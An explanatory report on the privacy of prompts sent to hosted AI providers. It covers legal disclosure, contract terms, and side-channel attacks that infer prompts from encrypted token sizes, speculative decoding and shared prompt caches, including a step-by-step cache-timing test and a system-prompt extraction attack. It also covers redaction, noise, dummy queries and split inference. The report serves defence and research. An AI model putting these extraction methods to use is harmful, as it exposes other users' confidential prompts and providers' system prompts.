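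OpenAI isn't the only provider in this position. By its account, Anthropic was willing to produce five million users' conversations in separate litigation, and both Wang and the newspaper relied on that as a precedent. Short retention helps because a provider can't hand over chats it no longer has. But as the preservation order showed, a court can require a provider to stop deleting chats from then on.

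Police can also demand chats. In the United States, they generally need a judge's warrant to get the content of messages from a provider, and a court may forbid the provider from telling the user. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026) cites a Washington Post review that found chatbot conversations in the public records of a dozen legal proceedings over two years. In many of these cases, investigators took the chats from the user's own device, where the provider's retention policy has no effect.

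Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a business that puts its clients' personal data into prompts remains responsible for that data. It needs a legal basis for using the data this way, must inform the people concerned, and must respond if they ask to see or erase their data. It can't properly inform them or handle their requests without knowing which companies hold copies and for how long. If a breach is likely to put people at risk, the business has 72 hours from learning of it to notify the regulator.

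The GDPR also requires a contract with the provider. As the *Anthropic Data Processing Addendum GDPR Article 28 compliance review guide* explains, it must cover security, subcontractors, help with people's requests about their data, audits, and deletion or return of the data when the service ends. The regulation allows longer storage where EU or member-state law requires it, but has no equivalent general exception for foreign court orders. An American preservation order can therefore put a provider under conflicting legal duties, which may affect its European customers.

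### Clauses against copying the model

The contract also protects the provider's model. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers to reverse engineer or duplicate the service, use it to train competing models, or help anyone else do so. The consumer terms contain similar bans and also prohibit harvesting data from the service. These clauses are aimed partly at distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

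Providers need such clauses because other laws don't fully protect them. American trade secret law treats reverse engineering as a legitimate way to discover a secret, so a provider that wants to forbid it needs a contract. Copyright is unlikely to help much with outputs. For example, Anthropic's consumer terms assign any rights the company has in an answer to the user, so it would be awkward for the company to sue that user for copying the text.

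A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If a developer trains a model on answers that other users have posted online, the provider may have no contract with that developer. A competitor can also buy access through resellers or open accounts under false names, so the provider first has to find out who is behind the accounts.

Enforcement is harder still when the competitor is abroad. The provider has to persuade a court to accept jurisdiction and then get the judgment enforced where the competitor has assets. The United States and China have no treaty requiring them to enforce each other's civil judgments. Local law may also limit the clause. EU law protects some decompiling done to make programs work together, and Anthropic's consumer terms ban reverse engineering except where the law prohibits such a ban.

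Closing the account is much quicker than suing and requires no foreign court. It stops further copying, but the provider can't take back outputs the customer has already collected. These clauses therefore work best against established companies with assets and reputations to lose, and offer little protection against an anonymous buyer in another country.

### Who would notice, and what would follow

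A customer can test each promise by asking who would find out if the other side broke it.

| Promise | Who might notice a breach | Immediate response |
|---|---|---|
| No training on prompts | Mainly the provider's staff | Demand an explanation and stop using the service |
| Deletion or ZDR | The provider, an auditor, or a customer whose canary goes off | Demand deletion and replace exposed passwords |
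| Limited human review | The provider, or a customer with its own access logs | Ask who read the prompt and why |
| Notice of subcontractors | A customer who traces the route | Object or leave |
| No copying of the model | The provider, through unusual traffic | Close the account or sue |

The provider could break most of the promises that protect the customer, and it is also the party most likely to know if it did. Access logs and independent audits reduce this problem somewhat. Outsiders would find it particularly hard to prove that a provider broke a promise not to train on customers' prompts, because training on a prompt can improve a model even if the model never repeats it.

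Compensation may also be small. Anthropic's consumer terms limit its total liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous six months, as far as the law allows. Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120 under that cap. For business customers testing unfinished "beta" services, the limit is the lesser of $1,000 or the previous year's fees. The GDPR gives people a separate right to compensation and lets regulators impose fines, which go to the state.

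A large customer can negotiate better terms and should ask for a higher liability cap for breaches of confidentiality, a fixed deadline for breach notices, its own access logs, and a ban on changing ZDR without its consent. Even a generous settlement can't make a leaked product design secret again. If losing a secret would cost more than the provider would pay, the customer should keep it out of the prompt or use a technical protection that doesn't depend on the provider's good conduct.

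## What encrypted traffic and shared servers reveal

A provider that honours its contract may still leak prompts through side channels. Someone watching a user's encrypted connection can learn about a conversation from the size and timing of the messages, and another customer of the same provider can learn about it from how quickly the shared server responds. Neither attacker needs to break the encryption or, unlike someone who physically attacks a server's memory, touch the machines.

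### From message sizes to token lengths

Chat services usually stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. TLS hides the text of each message but not its length, because encryption adds only a constant number of bytes. Each message also contains formatting data around the token. If that data is always the same size, an observer can subtract it to find the token's length.

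Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NetEcho*, measured an overhead of 102 bytes in DeepSeek's web chatbot. Suppose an observer records five messages from such a service:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message size in bytes | 103 | 107 | 105 | 108 | 107 |
| Size minus 102 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Actual token | I | have | an | itchy | rash |

The observer can calculate the second row but has to guess the third. A token usually includes the space before the word, so "have" counts as five characters. Some services repeat the whole answer so far in every message, so the observer subtracts the size of the previous message instead.

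DeepSeek's API reveals less because it puts one to three tokens in each message, with about 264 bytes of overhead per token. An 804-byte message must contain three tokens, whose combined text is 804 − 3 × 264 = 12 characters long. The observer can't tell the length of each token.

Even a complete list of lengths fits many different texts. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the sentence "She has a [noun] and a [noun]", where the first noun has four letters and the second has five. English has nearly 800,000 ways to complete it, so an attacker also needs to know which ones are likely.

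### Recovering the text

Weiss and colleagues used language models to make these guesses. They trained one model to guess the first sentence of an answer from its token lengths, because assistants often open with stock phrases. A second model guessed each later sentence from its token lengths and the sentence before it. Both models learned the target assistant's style from sample answers, which anyone can collect by using the service. The attack accurately reconstructed 29% of answers and revealed the topic of 55%. It recovers only the answer, but an answer often repeats the question or makes it obvious.

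Eleven of the 16 services the researchers examined in early 2024 were vulnerable, including ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude. Google's Bard and GitHub Copilot were not, and the status of the other three was uncertain. Cloudflare, which hosts models and runs a gateway to other providers, worked with the researchers on a fix and now adds a field of random length to each message. OpenAI's API later began to vary the number of tokens per message, which defeated the original method, according to Zhang and colleagues.

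Their own attack, NetEcho, works under these newer conditions and also tries to recover the prompt. The attacker must know which app the victim uses and roughly what people ask it. The attacker first sends the app thousands of similar questions and records the traffic. NetEcho then classifies the topic of the victim's traffic and finds recorded conversations with a similar pattern. A language model writes an answer on the same subject, using only tokens that fit the observed lengths, and a second model guesses the prompt. NetEcho sends that guess to the app, checks whether the resulting traffic resembles the victim's more closely, and repeats this three times.

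The team tested NetEcho on 1,200 medical and legal conversations, spending about $55 on API fees and using 150 hours of GPU time. They report an average success rate of 95%, but count an attack as successful if the recovered text is at least 50% similar to the original. The medical prompts were also filled-in questionnaires that differed little from one another. On a measure of similarity in meaning, the recorded lookalikes already scored 0.94 out of 1 before NetEcho reconstructed anything, and its final guesses scored 0.94 to 0.96.

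The legal prompts are a better test because they were separate contract clauses. Similarity in meaning rose from 0.47 to between 0.54 and 0.58, and letter-by-letter similarity rose from 0.31 to about 0.45. An observer would learn what the clause was about and perhaps some of its phrases. The recovered answers were closer to the originals, with letter-by-letter scores of 0.49 to 0.94 depending on the service. Names and account numbers should be especially hard to recover, because length alone does little to identify them.

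### Recognising the topic

A censor or an employer may only want to know who is asking about a certain subject. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft tested how well an observer could do this with 28 commercially hosted models. They chose one topic, whether money laundering is legal, and sent each model 100 phrasings of the question, 100 times each, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted messages and tested them on phrasings left out of the training.

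The score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, with recall, the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. Scores were lower for Google's Gemini models, at 82% to 84%, and Amazon's Nova models, at 71% to 78%. Sizes usually revealed more than timing. For Mistral Large, one type of classifier scored 100% with sizes alone and 64% with timing alone.

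Almost half the conversations in this dataset were about money laundering. On a real network the share would be tiny, so even a low rate of false alarms could swamp the correct ones. If there are 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic, then

precision = r / (r + 10,000 f)

where r is the recall and f is the share of unrelated conversations that the classifier flags by mistake. McDonald and Bar Or project that for 17 models an observer could catch a fifth of the target conversations with 100% precision.

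This projection assumes that f is zero because the classifiers raised no false alarms in the test at that setting. But the published figures fit a test set of only about 2,340 unrelated conversations, a fifth of the total. By the same rule of thumb as for silent canaries, finding no false alarms in a set that size only shows that f is probably below 0.13%. If f were that high, precision would be about 1.5%, with more than 60 false alarms for every correct one. The test results are consistent with both this figure and the projected 100%. A single false alarm also seems to explain why the projected precision for several models falls from 100% to 10.5% when the classifier has to catch half the target conversations.

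The researchers warn that they are extrapolating. They add that a real attacker could do better than they did, since accuracy rose with more training data and an observer could wait until the same person's traffic had triggered several alarms. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reports no sign that anyone has used the attack outside the laboratory.

### Patterns from faster decoding

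Many servers use speculative decoding to produce answers faster. A fast method, often a smaller model, guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all at once. When the guesses are right, the server sends several tokens together. Predictable passages therefore produce larger messages than surprising ones, even if the service hides the length of each token.

In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) used the pattern to identify which of 50 known medical questions a user had asked. In one experiment, the server was more than 1,500 miles from the user. The attack identified the right question 77.6% of the time when the model's answers varied little, and 24% of the time at a setting that made them more random. Random guessing would have been right 2% of the time. An attack based on timing alone was right 14.4% of the time, because network delays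 added noise to the signal.

Accuracy fell sharply when the attacker didn't know the exact wording. In tests on local machines with rephrased questions, it was 40% at best and about 20% for two of the three decoding methods. The classifier also had to choose from its list of 50 every time, so the experiment didn't measure a false-alarm rate for users who ask about something else.

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation. The team ran ten small open models on its own server, although the paper's full title mentions "cloud" services. It sent each model 60 prompts, 100 times each, from six broad categories such as summarising and writing code. A classifier given only the traffic of the answers identified the right category for 67.4% of conversations with prompts it hadn't encountered before, compared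 with 16.7% for guessing. The paper's abstract gives a higher average of 76.7%.

The team's test of AI agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to complete a task, is more worrying for businesses. The classifier used the encrypted traffic between a group of cooperating agents and their model to identify which of ten kinds of task the agents were doing, and it was right about 85% of the time. Without any information about message sizes, it was still right in 54% to 59% of cases, because the rhythm of calls differs between tasks. Hiding message sizes would therefore not be enough to hide what a company's agents are working on. These were also laboratory results, and the classifier was given the start and end of each task, which an attacker on a real network would have to work out.

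### Reading another customer's cache

The second family of attacks requires only an account with the victim's provider. It exploits prefix caching, the reuse of stored keys and values when a new prompt begins like an earlier one. This reuse doesn't change the answer, because a token's keys and values depend only on that token and those before it. But it does make the first token of the answer arrive sooner. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) tested a small model on one GPU and found that the first token took 22% as long to arrive when the prompt was cached.

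If customers share a cache, an attacker can send a guess at another customer's prompt and time the response. Suppose a law firm starts every prompt with the same long template, followed by a client's name. Someone who knows the template could try it with different names, and an unusually fast response would suggest that the firm had recently asked about that client.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, developed a test for such sharing that needs only two accounts:

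1. The "victim" account sends a prompt of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else could plausibly have sent.
2. The "attacker" account sends a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending, and measures the time to the first token. If the accounts share a cache, this should be a cache hit.
3. For comparison, the testers also time a completely new random prompt, which must be a miss.
4. They repeat this until they have 250 times of each kind.

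If there is no shared cache, both sets of times come from the same distribution. To check this, the testers use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two curves:

D = max over t of [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)]

Here F(t) is the share of responses that began within t seconds. Network delays make individual times noisy, but a large D over hundreds of measurements is unlikely to be due to chance. Gu and colleagues reported caching only if the probability of such a gap without caching was below one in 100 million. They set a stricter limit when they ran several tests on the same service. Each test cost at most $8.44 on the chat models they audited.

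Researchers tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 and found caching at 8. Seven of these shared a cache among all customers for at least one model: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI, this affected a text-embedding model. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku each shared a cache only within an organisation. At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them, and OpenAI closed the leak before publication.

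The test shows that an attacker can confirm a good guess, which is much easier than reading an unknown prompt. Gu and colleagues tried to extract prompts one token at a time and failed, because they couldn't reliably detect a single extra cached token and one mistake ruins every later guess. Repeating a measurement doesn't help much, because the attacker's first attempt puts the guess into the cache. The signal disappeared for very short prompts and was strong only above about 1,000 tokens.

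Researchers have extracted text under easier conditions. In *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024), the attacker uses a company's chatbot to load its secret system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) into the cache. The attacker then queries the model directly and reconstructs the prompt from the response times. Gu and colleagues doubt that this would work against a real service. The attack ran without network delays, had to clear the cache between attempts, and needed over 200 measurements per token on average.

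Addagada reports that this attack and two similar ones have reached success rates of up to 100% against unprotected installations of vLLM and a similar program, SGLang. This is a serious concern for a company that runs its own server for several departments, because an employee on the same network faces far less noise than a stranger on the internet.

### What the defences cost

| Defence | Effect | Cost | Who uses it |
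|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding of each message | Whisper Leak's score for GPT-4o mini on Azure fell from 97.5% to 92.9% | Up to 8.7 times as many bytes of text | Cloudflare, OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Padding to a fixed size | Reduced Wei and colleagues' attack to guessing | 230 times as many bytes of text | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in their own chatbots, with batching |
| Batching five tokens per message | Score for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini fell from 98.2% to 94.8%, and further for most other models tested | Text appears in small bursts | Google, Anthropic and Alibaba send several tokens at once |
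| Fake messages | Score for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini fell from 98.1% to 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic | No known adopter |
| Random delay | Weaker than sending at a constant rate | Slower answers | No known adopter |
| Separate caches | Stops leaks between customers | Server recomputes beginnings that customers share | OpenAI and Anthropic by organisation, DeepSeek by user |

The figure of 230 overstates the increase in message size because Wei and colleagues counted only the text and left out the overhead. With 102 bytes of overhead around each token, padding each token's text to 1,024 bytes makes the whole message about ten times larger. An answer of 1,000 tokens would then take 1.1 megabytes. Most users would hardly notice the extra data, but a provider with millions of users would.

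Batching adds delay instead. At 50 tokens per second, a batch of five makes new text appear every tenth of a second, which is barely visible. Larger batches protect better but make the answer jerky, and how well they protect depends on the decoding method. When Wei and colleagues combined the output of 20 decoding steps, the attack's accuracy fell from 65% to 9% for one method but only from 100% to 52% for another.

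The small falls in Whisper Leak's score matter more when the topic is rare. For models that scored 90% to 93% without any new defence, the classifier's projected precision was at most 2.3% when it had to catch a tenth of the target conversations. McDonald and Bar Or judge that the padded version is probably no longer a practical risk with current techniques. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or never replied. The Whisper Leak results for all 28 models predate these fixes.

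A provider's padding may also fail to protect people who use apps built on its API, because many of these apps receive the answer from the provider and stream it to the user again, one token at a time. Zhang and colleagues built a typical chatbot of this kind on GPT-4o, whose API sends tokens in batches. An observer of the traffic between the chatbot and the user could still identify which of ten topics was being discussed about 90% of the time. Few developers add padding themselves, because popular web frameworks don't support it.

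Separate caches probably offer the best trade-off in the table. Gu and colleagues expect them to keep most of the speed advantage, since strangers rarely send prompts with the same long beginning, but they didn't measure this. A server can separate customers by mixing a secret value for each customer into the label of each cache entry, so that identical prompts from two customers get different labels. In Addagada's simulations, this step alone provided the full protection. *CachePrune* (2026) proposes a compromise in which customers share only the entries that a filter marks as harmless, so any secret the filter misses remains exposed. A provider can also delay cache hits until they look like misses, which still saves computation but removes the faster response for customers.

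There is little evidence from live services for most of these measures. Zhou and colleagues found that researchers test defences on production services less than half as often as they test attacks.

Users can protect themselves from traffic analysis by turning off streaming where the service allows it. The observer then sees only the total length of the answer and how long it took. Red Hot Cyber reports that Microsoft also recommends using a VPN and avoiding sensitive topics on untrusted networks. A VPN hides from the local network which service the user is contacting, but much of the pattern of sizes and timing remains visible in the VPN traffic, and the VPN company can see it too. App developers can check their service by recording the traffic of a few known answers. If the message sizes vary with token length, the app needs padding or larger batches, whatever its provider does.

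## Removing or blurring sensitive details before sending

Padding and separate caches keep outsiders from learning about a prompt, but the provider still reads it. A customer who wants to keep something from the provider can remove or change it before sending the prompt. This needs no help from the provider, and it limits what a thief can take from a breached host or a court can demand from old logs. The answer is usually worse, though, because the model has less information.

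### Replacing names and numbers

Redaction software runs on the customer's machines. It searches the prompt for sensitive details, replaces each one with a label, and records what each label stands for. When the answer comes back, the software replaces the labels in it with the original details.

Suppose a manager writes, "Draft a letter to Nora Lindqvist, 901-555-0142, our only forklift trainer in Memphis, about her absence since her surgery in May." Before the provider receives the sentence, software replaces the name and number with PERSON-1 and PHONE-1. The model writes "Dear PERSON-1", and the software restores the name so that the manager sees "Dear Nora Lindqvist". Each person needs a separate label so that the model can tell them apart. The software also has to replace the details in earlier turns of the conversation.

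Simple search patterns can find email addresses and phone numbers, which have a fixed format, but not names, which don't. Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Redacting Personal Data*, tested several designs on 100 synthetic CVs. Search patterns plus the applicant's name, which the software already knew, caught 88.9% of the personal details but missed every referee's name. Adding a small language model that recognises names caught everything. It took about 13 milliseconds, which hardly matters when the main model needs nine seconds to answer. However, the test was easy because all the CVs had the same layout and the referees shared just five names.

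Sensitive details are much harder to remove from longer and messier documents. In *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, Beskorovainyi (2026) ran existing tools on 1,000 synthetic British documents, including contracts and medical summaries. The best tool found 95% of identifiers, such as card numbers, and 89% of names, addresses and organisations. But the average document contained about 26 such details, and the tool left at least one completely visible in 58% of documents. If errors were independent, even a tool that caught 98% of details would miss at least one in 41% of documents containing 26 of them.

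OpenAI has released a free detection model called Privacy Filter, which customers can run themselves. In Beskorovainyi's test, it left a sensitive detail visible in 81% of the documents, mostly because it doesn't look for organisations. When organisations weren't counted, the figure was 33%. Beskorovainyi's own tool, which combines two existing ones with extra rules, left a detail visible in 0.2% of documents. But Beskorovainyi developed it on documents from the same generator as the test documents, and didn't test any of the tools on real ones.

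Restoring the details failed in only one of 760 English answers. In Russian, about 5% of the name labels were restored incorrectly, mainly because the software chose the wrong grammatical form of a surname. Models also occasionally invented labels for people or organisations that weren't in the document, and no software can restore those.

### Credentials, code and the quality of answers

Access keys are easy to detect if they follow a known format, but a password can be any string of characters. Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Redactor*, measured what a combination of search patterns and name recognition missed in synthetic prompts:

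| Type of prompt | Sensitive items left intact | Items left at least partly visible |
|---|---|---|
| Prose with personal data | 7.0% | 15.3% |
| Configuration files with credentials | 16.2% | 31.8% |
| Proprietary code | 42.8% | 58.5% |

Much of what makes code sensitive, such as internal function names and database structures, is hard to detect because it looks like any other code. A company can improve detection by adding its own patterns. The tool missed 80% of employee numbers at first, but none after one rule describing their format was added. For credentials, a simpler solution is to keep them out of any file that people or coding agents send to a model, since the real password is almost never needed to find a bug.

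Redaction also made the answers worse. Agyemang and colleagues used a language model to compare answers to the original and redacted prompts, and it rated the answer to the original as better 75% to 80% of the time. Each comparison used only 20 to 50 prompts, and a small model wrote the answers. A stronger model might give better answers to prompts containing labels.

Realistic fake values may preserve a prompt's meaning better than labels. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) replaced each sensitive detail with an invented one of the same type, such as one name with another. The results scored 94.85% for similarity in meaning to the original, compared with 81.59% for labels. When Jathanna asked a language model to recover the real values, it recovered none from 100 prompts with fake values and 1.53% of the values hidden behind labels.

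Fake values can mislead the model, though. An invented date of birth may change medical advice without the user noticing, and an invented address is useless for finding a nearby pharmacy. When someone asks about local services, Jathanna's software instead changes the house number by two to eight. The user gets a useful answer, but the provider learns roughly where the user is.

### What the context gives away

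From the manager's letter, the provider still learns that the company's only forklift trainer in Memphis had surgery in May. Any colleague would know who that is. The provider may also know the employer's name from the billing account, so removing the name from the prompt may not hide it.

Facts that seem harmless on their own can together identify someone. Jathanna cites an estimate by the privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney that ZIP code, date of birth and gender are enough to single out 87% of Americans. Agyemang and colleagues tested redaction on 20 prompts that described people only by their roles and relationships. A small language model judged that 95% of the redacted prompts still identified the person or organisation, the same share as before redaction. Having a local model rephrase the prompts didn't help. The sample is tiny, but the result is plausible, because the identifying facts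 are often what the question is about.

Counting missed names therefore overstates how well a tool protects people. *RAT-Bench* (2026) instead measures whether a language model can identify the person after redaction, using US census data to estimate how many people share the remaining attributes. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026), which extends the test to Malaysia, explains that a person counts as identified if the attacker recovers a direct identifier, such as a name, or if the remaining facts give an estimated chance of identification above 20%. A chance above 20% roughly means that fewer than five people fit the description. A company can apply the same standard to a sample of its own redacted prompts.

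Users may not notice how much they reveal. According to the University at Buffalo's *Protecting Privacy as You Chat* (2026), researchers collected nearly 250,000 real queries and marked more than 150,000 phrases that disclosed private information, such as travel plans or opinions. They used the data to train small models that could run on a phone and warn the user before a prompt is sent. The work is preliminary, but a warning lets the user decide whether a detail is necessary, which automatic redaction can't judge reliably.

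### Replacing words at random

Redaction offers no guarantee about the details it misses. Local differential privacy does offer a mathematical guarantee, by changing the prompt at random on the user's device so that the provider can't be sure what the original was. A random method M satisfies ε-local differential privacy if, for any two inputs x and x′ and any output y,

Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) = y]

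No output is more than e^ε times as likely under one input as under another. At ε = 0, the output is equally likely whatever the user wrote, so it reveals nothing about the input and is useless. Larger values of ε allow the output to reveal more.

The simplest method is randomised replacement. Take a list of 1,000 words. The software keeps the true word with probability

p = e^ε / (e^ε + 999)

and otherwise picks one of the other 999 words, each with probability 1 / (e^ε + 999). Dividing the first probability by the second gives exactly e^ε, so the method just meets the definition.

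| ε | e^ε | Chance of keeping the true word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 148 | 12.9% |
| 7 | 1,097 | 52.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 95.7% |

At ε = 1 almost every word is wrong, and no model could answer the prompt. At ε = 10 the prompt is readable, but the provider can be about 96% sure of each word even without context. At values in between, the text is damaged for the user, and a provider with a good language model may still guess some of the original words from the words around them.

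The loss of privacy also grows with the length of the prompt. If the software replaces each word independently, the probabilities multiply, so the values of ε add up. For 100 words at ε = 10 each, the guarantee for the whole prompt is ε = 1,000, which is meaningless in practice. Keeping the total at 10 would require ε = 0.1 per word, and the software would then keep the true word 0.11% of the time, compared with 0.10% if it picked words at random.

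Repetition causes a similar problem. If a name appears ten times and the software randomises each occurrence separately at ε = 7, about five will stay unchanged. The replacements will hardly ever match one another, so the real name stands out. The software can avoid this by using the same replacement throughout, as redaction tools do.

Researchers often use a weaker definition, in which the allowed factor grows with the distance between two words' embeddings. It is then hard to tell whether the original word was "doctor" or "nurse", but easier to tell "doctor" from "volcano". This definition preserves more meaning, but its ε values aren't comparable with those in the table. Related methods alter the model's hidden states instead of the words.

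### Adding noise only where it matters

Most words in a prompt aren't sensitive, so a customer can add noise only to those that are and answer the riskiest prompts on a local model. Agyemang and colleagues got their best results by combining local answering with redaction and rephrasing. Only 0.6% of personal details in prose reached the cloud even partly readable, mostly because their software gave 94% of these prompts to a small local model instead of sending them. For code, it kept only 38% of prompts local, and 31.3% of sensitive items leaked.

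PRISM, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, combines local answering with noise. As Zhan, Shen and colleagues, in *PRISM*, describe it, software on the user's device looks for names, places and other details and estimates how sensitive the prompt is. Harmless prompts go to the cloud unchanged, and the most sensitive stay on the device. For those in between:

1. The software randomises each sensitive detail, first its category and then its value. In one example, a trip to New York with Alice in August becomes a trip to "Bibury Town in 2006 with my friend Monday".
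2. The cloud model writes a general outline of an answer to this garbled prompt.
3. A small model on the device, which has the original prompt, turns the outline into a proper answer.

PRISM scored 6.88 out of 10 on 160 prompts about travel, medicine, banking and general knowledge, with GPT-4o marking the answers. The cloud model alone scored 8.14, adding noise to every word scored 5.72, and the local model alone scored 5.09. PRISM took 7.9 seconds per answer, compared with 5.1 for the cloud model.

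These averages include prompts that PRISM sent unchanged, so they don't show how good the answers to garbled prompts were. Quality stayed fairly stable as ε varied from 0.01 to 100, which suggests that the cloud model contributes mainly a generic outline. That may be enough for a travel plan but not for a difficult legal question.

The privacy evidence is weaker. Zhan and colleagues report no attempt to recover the original details from the garbled prompts, and their guarantee covers only the details that the software detects. Its strength also depends on how many alternatives there are. With three options, as in their illustration, ε = 1 keeps the true one 58% of the time. For the most sensitive details, PRISM assigns most of its ε to the category. Under the team's formula, a larger ε means less noise, so the value gets stronger protection than the category, although the team describes the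 reverse.

### Hiding a question among dummies

Another option is to send the real question together with several false ones. The provider answers them all, and the user's software discards the answers it doesn't need. *Ask in the Crowd* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) develops a version that also adds noise.

In one example, a user asks about the highest salary for an embedded developer in the car industry with seven years' experience. The software keeps the opening of the question, up to the word "embedded", and a small local model writes other endings, such as one about systems engineers in Bangalore. The software adds noise to all the versions, shuffles them and records the position of the real one.

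The false endings have to be plausible. An attack that picked the most natural-sounding text found the real film review 98% of the time when the false endings were made of random words, but 14% of the time when the local model wrote them.

The protection did not reduce answer quality in a test on 1,000 real questions from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Qwen3-32B answered 72.6% of the factual questions correctly with or without it. The protection only partly hid the real question. GPT-4o-mini picked it out of ten questions 20% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing, and out of twenty 13% of the time, compared with 5%.

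The noise seems to do very little. In two other data sets, also at ε = 3, about 99.9% of the tokens were unchanged when the software converted the noisy versions back into text. That would explain the perfect answer quality, and it means the protection comes almost entirely from the dummies. Every version of the question has the same opening, so the provider learns the topic and any name that appears there.

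Liu and colleagues also prove that shuffling strengthens the privacy guarantee, but one step of the proof requires

k + 1 ≥ 16 · e^ε · ln(2/δ)

where k is the number of dummies and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. For ε = 3 and δ = 0.00001, this comes to about 3,900 versions of each question. The experiments used at most 50, so the proof doesn't cover them. The attack results are better evidence of what the method achieves.

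Dummies also cost money because the server has to process them. With 24 dummies and 80% of the text shared, reusing the cache reduced the server's processing time from 3.9 seconds to 1.0, still almost six times as long as the real question alone takes. The method covers only single questions. In a longer conversation, the user's follow-up could reveal which version was real unless the software also continued every false conversation.

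### Hiding the sender

If a prompt's content has to stay intact, the customer can try to hide who sent it. This requires that neither their internet address nor their payment can be linked to the prompt.

A relay hides the address by forwarding the request under its own. The Tor network uses a chain of relays, so that no single one knows both the user and the destination. Payment is harder, because the provider has to check that someone has paid without learning who. Blind signatures make this possible. In the classic version, the seller has a public key (N, e) and a private key d. The user's software creates a random token m, multiplies it by r^e for a secret random number r, and sends the result to be signed when the user pays. The seller computes

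(m · r^e)^d = m^d · r (mod N)

The software divides by r to get m^d, a valid signature on a token that the seller has never seen. When someone later spends the token, the seller can verify the signature but can't tell which purchase the token came from.

*LLM-Tor* sells credits this way and has users redeem them over Tor. Its server forwards the prompts to the model, so whoever runs the server may also be able to read them. The Open Anonymity Project's *oa-chat* obtains a new access key for each session so that the provider can't use the key to link conversations. *ZK API Usage Credits* proposes a prepaid system in which a user could deposit $100 in digital currency and make 500 requests that the provider can't link to the depositor or to each other. All three rely on having many users. If only one person bought a token this morning and one token is spent at noon, the timing reveals who bought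 it.

The text can also identify an anonymous user. A pasted CV does this directly, and less obvious details can do it too. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent internet access and pseudonymous profiles or conversations. The agent identified, with high precision, users of the Hacker News forum and people who had taken part in Anthropic's research interviews, a task that would take a human investigator hours. To match people across two collections of text, the team's software extracts identifying facts, searches for similar profiles and then compares the best candidates in detail.

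Habits of spelling, punctuation and phrasing can also help the provider identify the user, especially if it has earlier conversations from that person's named account. Separate sessions help by giving the provider less text to compare. But if two sessions mention the same unreleased product, the provider can connect them regardless of how the user paid. Zhan and colleagues give a similar example of two records without names that both mention the owner of a black dog. Someone relying on anonymous access therefore needs to remove distinctive details, and should avoid using it to continue a conversation from a named account.

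## Sending disguised text or internal model states

The methods in this section send the provider hidden states or coded text, which its machines can compute with but its staff can't simply read. Redaction and dummy questions, by contrast, send readable text, some of it missing or false. Because these methods keep the question intact, the answer can be almost as good as usual. But most of these disguises have no proof of security, and researchers have broken several of them.

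### Split inference

In split inference, the user's device runs the first layers of the model and sends the resulting hidden states to the provider, which runs the rest. The provider shares only the embedding table and those first layers. If the provider runs the last layer, it chooses the output tokens and can read the answer, so some designs also give the user the final layers.

*Reconstruction Attack-Resistant Inference Paradigm for LLM Cloud Services* (Ye, Luo and colleagues, AAAI conference, 2026) reports that ten of the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, need 4.06 GB of memory on the user's device, or 1.02 GB when compressed. A phone can hold that, but the provider has then released almost a third of the model's layers. The device must also run its layers again for every new token and wait for the server each time.

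Ye and colleagues also found that hidden states are easy to turn back into text, for two reasons. First, token embeddings lie far apart. When the team mixed the embeddings of up to eight random tokens in random proportions, the token closest to the mixture, out of the whole vocabulary, was almost always one of the eight. An embedding can therefore be quite distorted and still identify the right token. Second, the early layers hardly change a hidden state's direction, so it stays close to that of the original embedding.

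The simplest attack treats each hidden state as an embedding and picks the token whose embedding is closest in direction. A stronger attack searches for embeddings that would produce the observed states. This requires the weights of the user's layers, which the provider has. The table gives the word overlap between the recovered and original text for Llama-3-8B.

| Layers run by the user | Direct matching | Search using the weights |
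|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 96% | 100% |
| 10 | 88% | 91% |
| 15 | 67% | 93% |
| 20 | 40% | 84% |
| 25 | 23% | 84% |

Even after 25 layers, the search produced a readable version of a passage about Apple's headquarters. Running more layers locally therefore exposes more of the provider's weights without protecting the prompt.

The same problem affects systems that spread a model's layers over several companies' or volunteers' computers. In *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025) recovered over 90% of the prompt text with two attacks, and typically over 50% with a third that worked under tighter constraints.

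### Recovering the exact prompt

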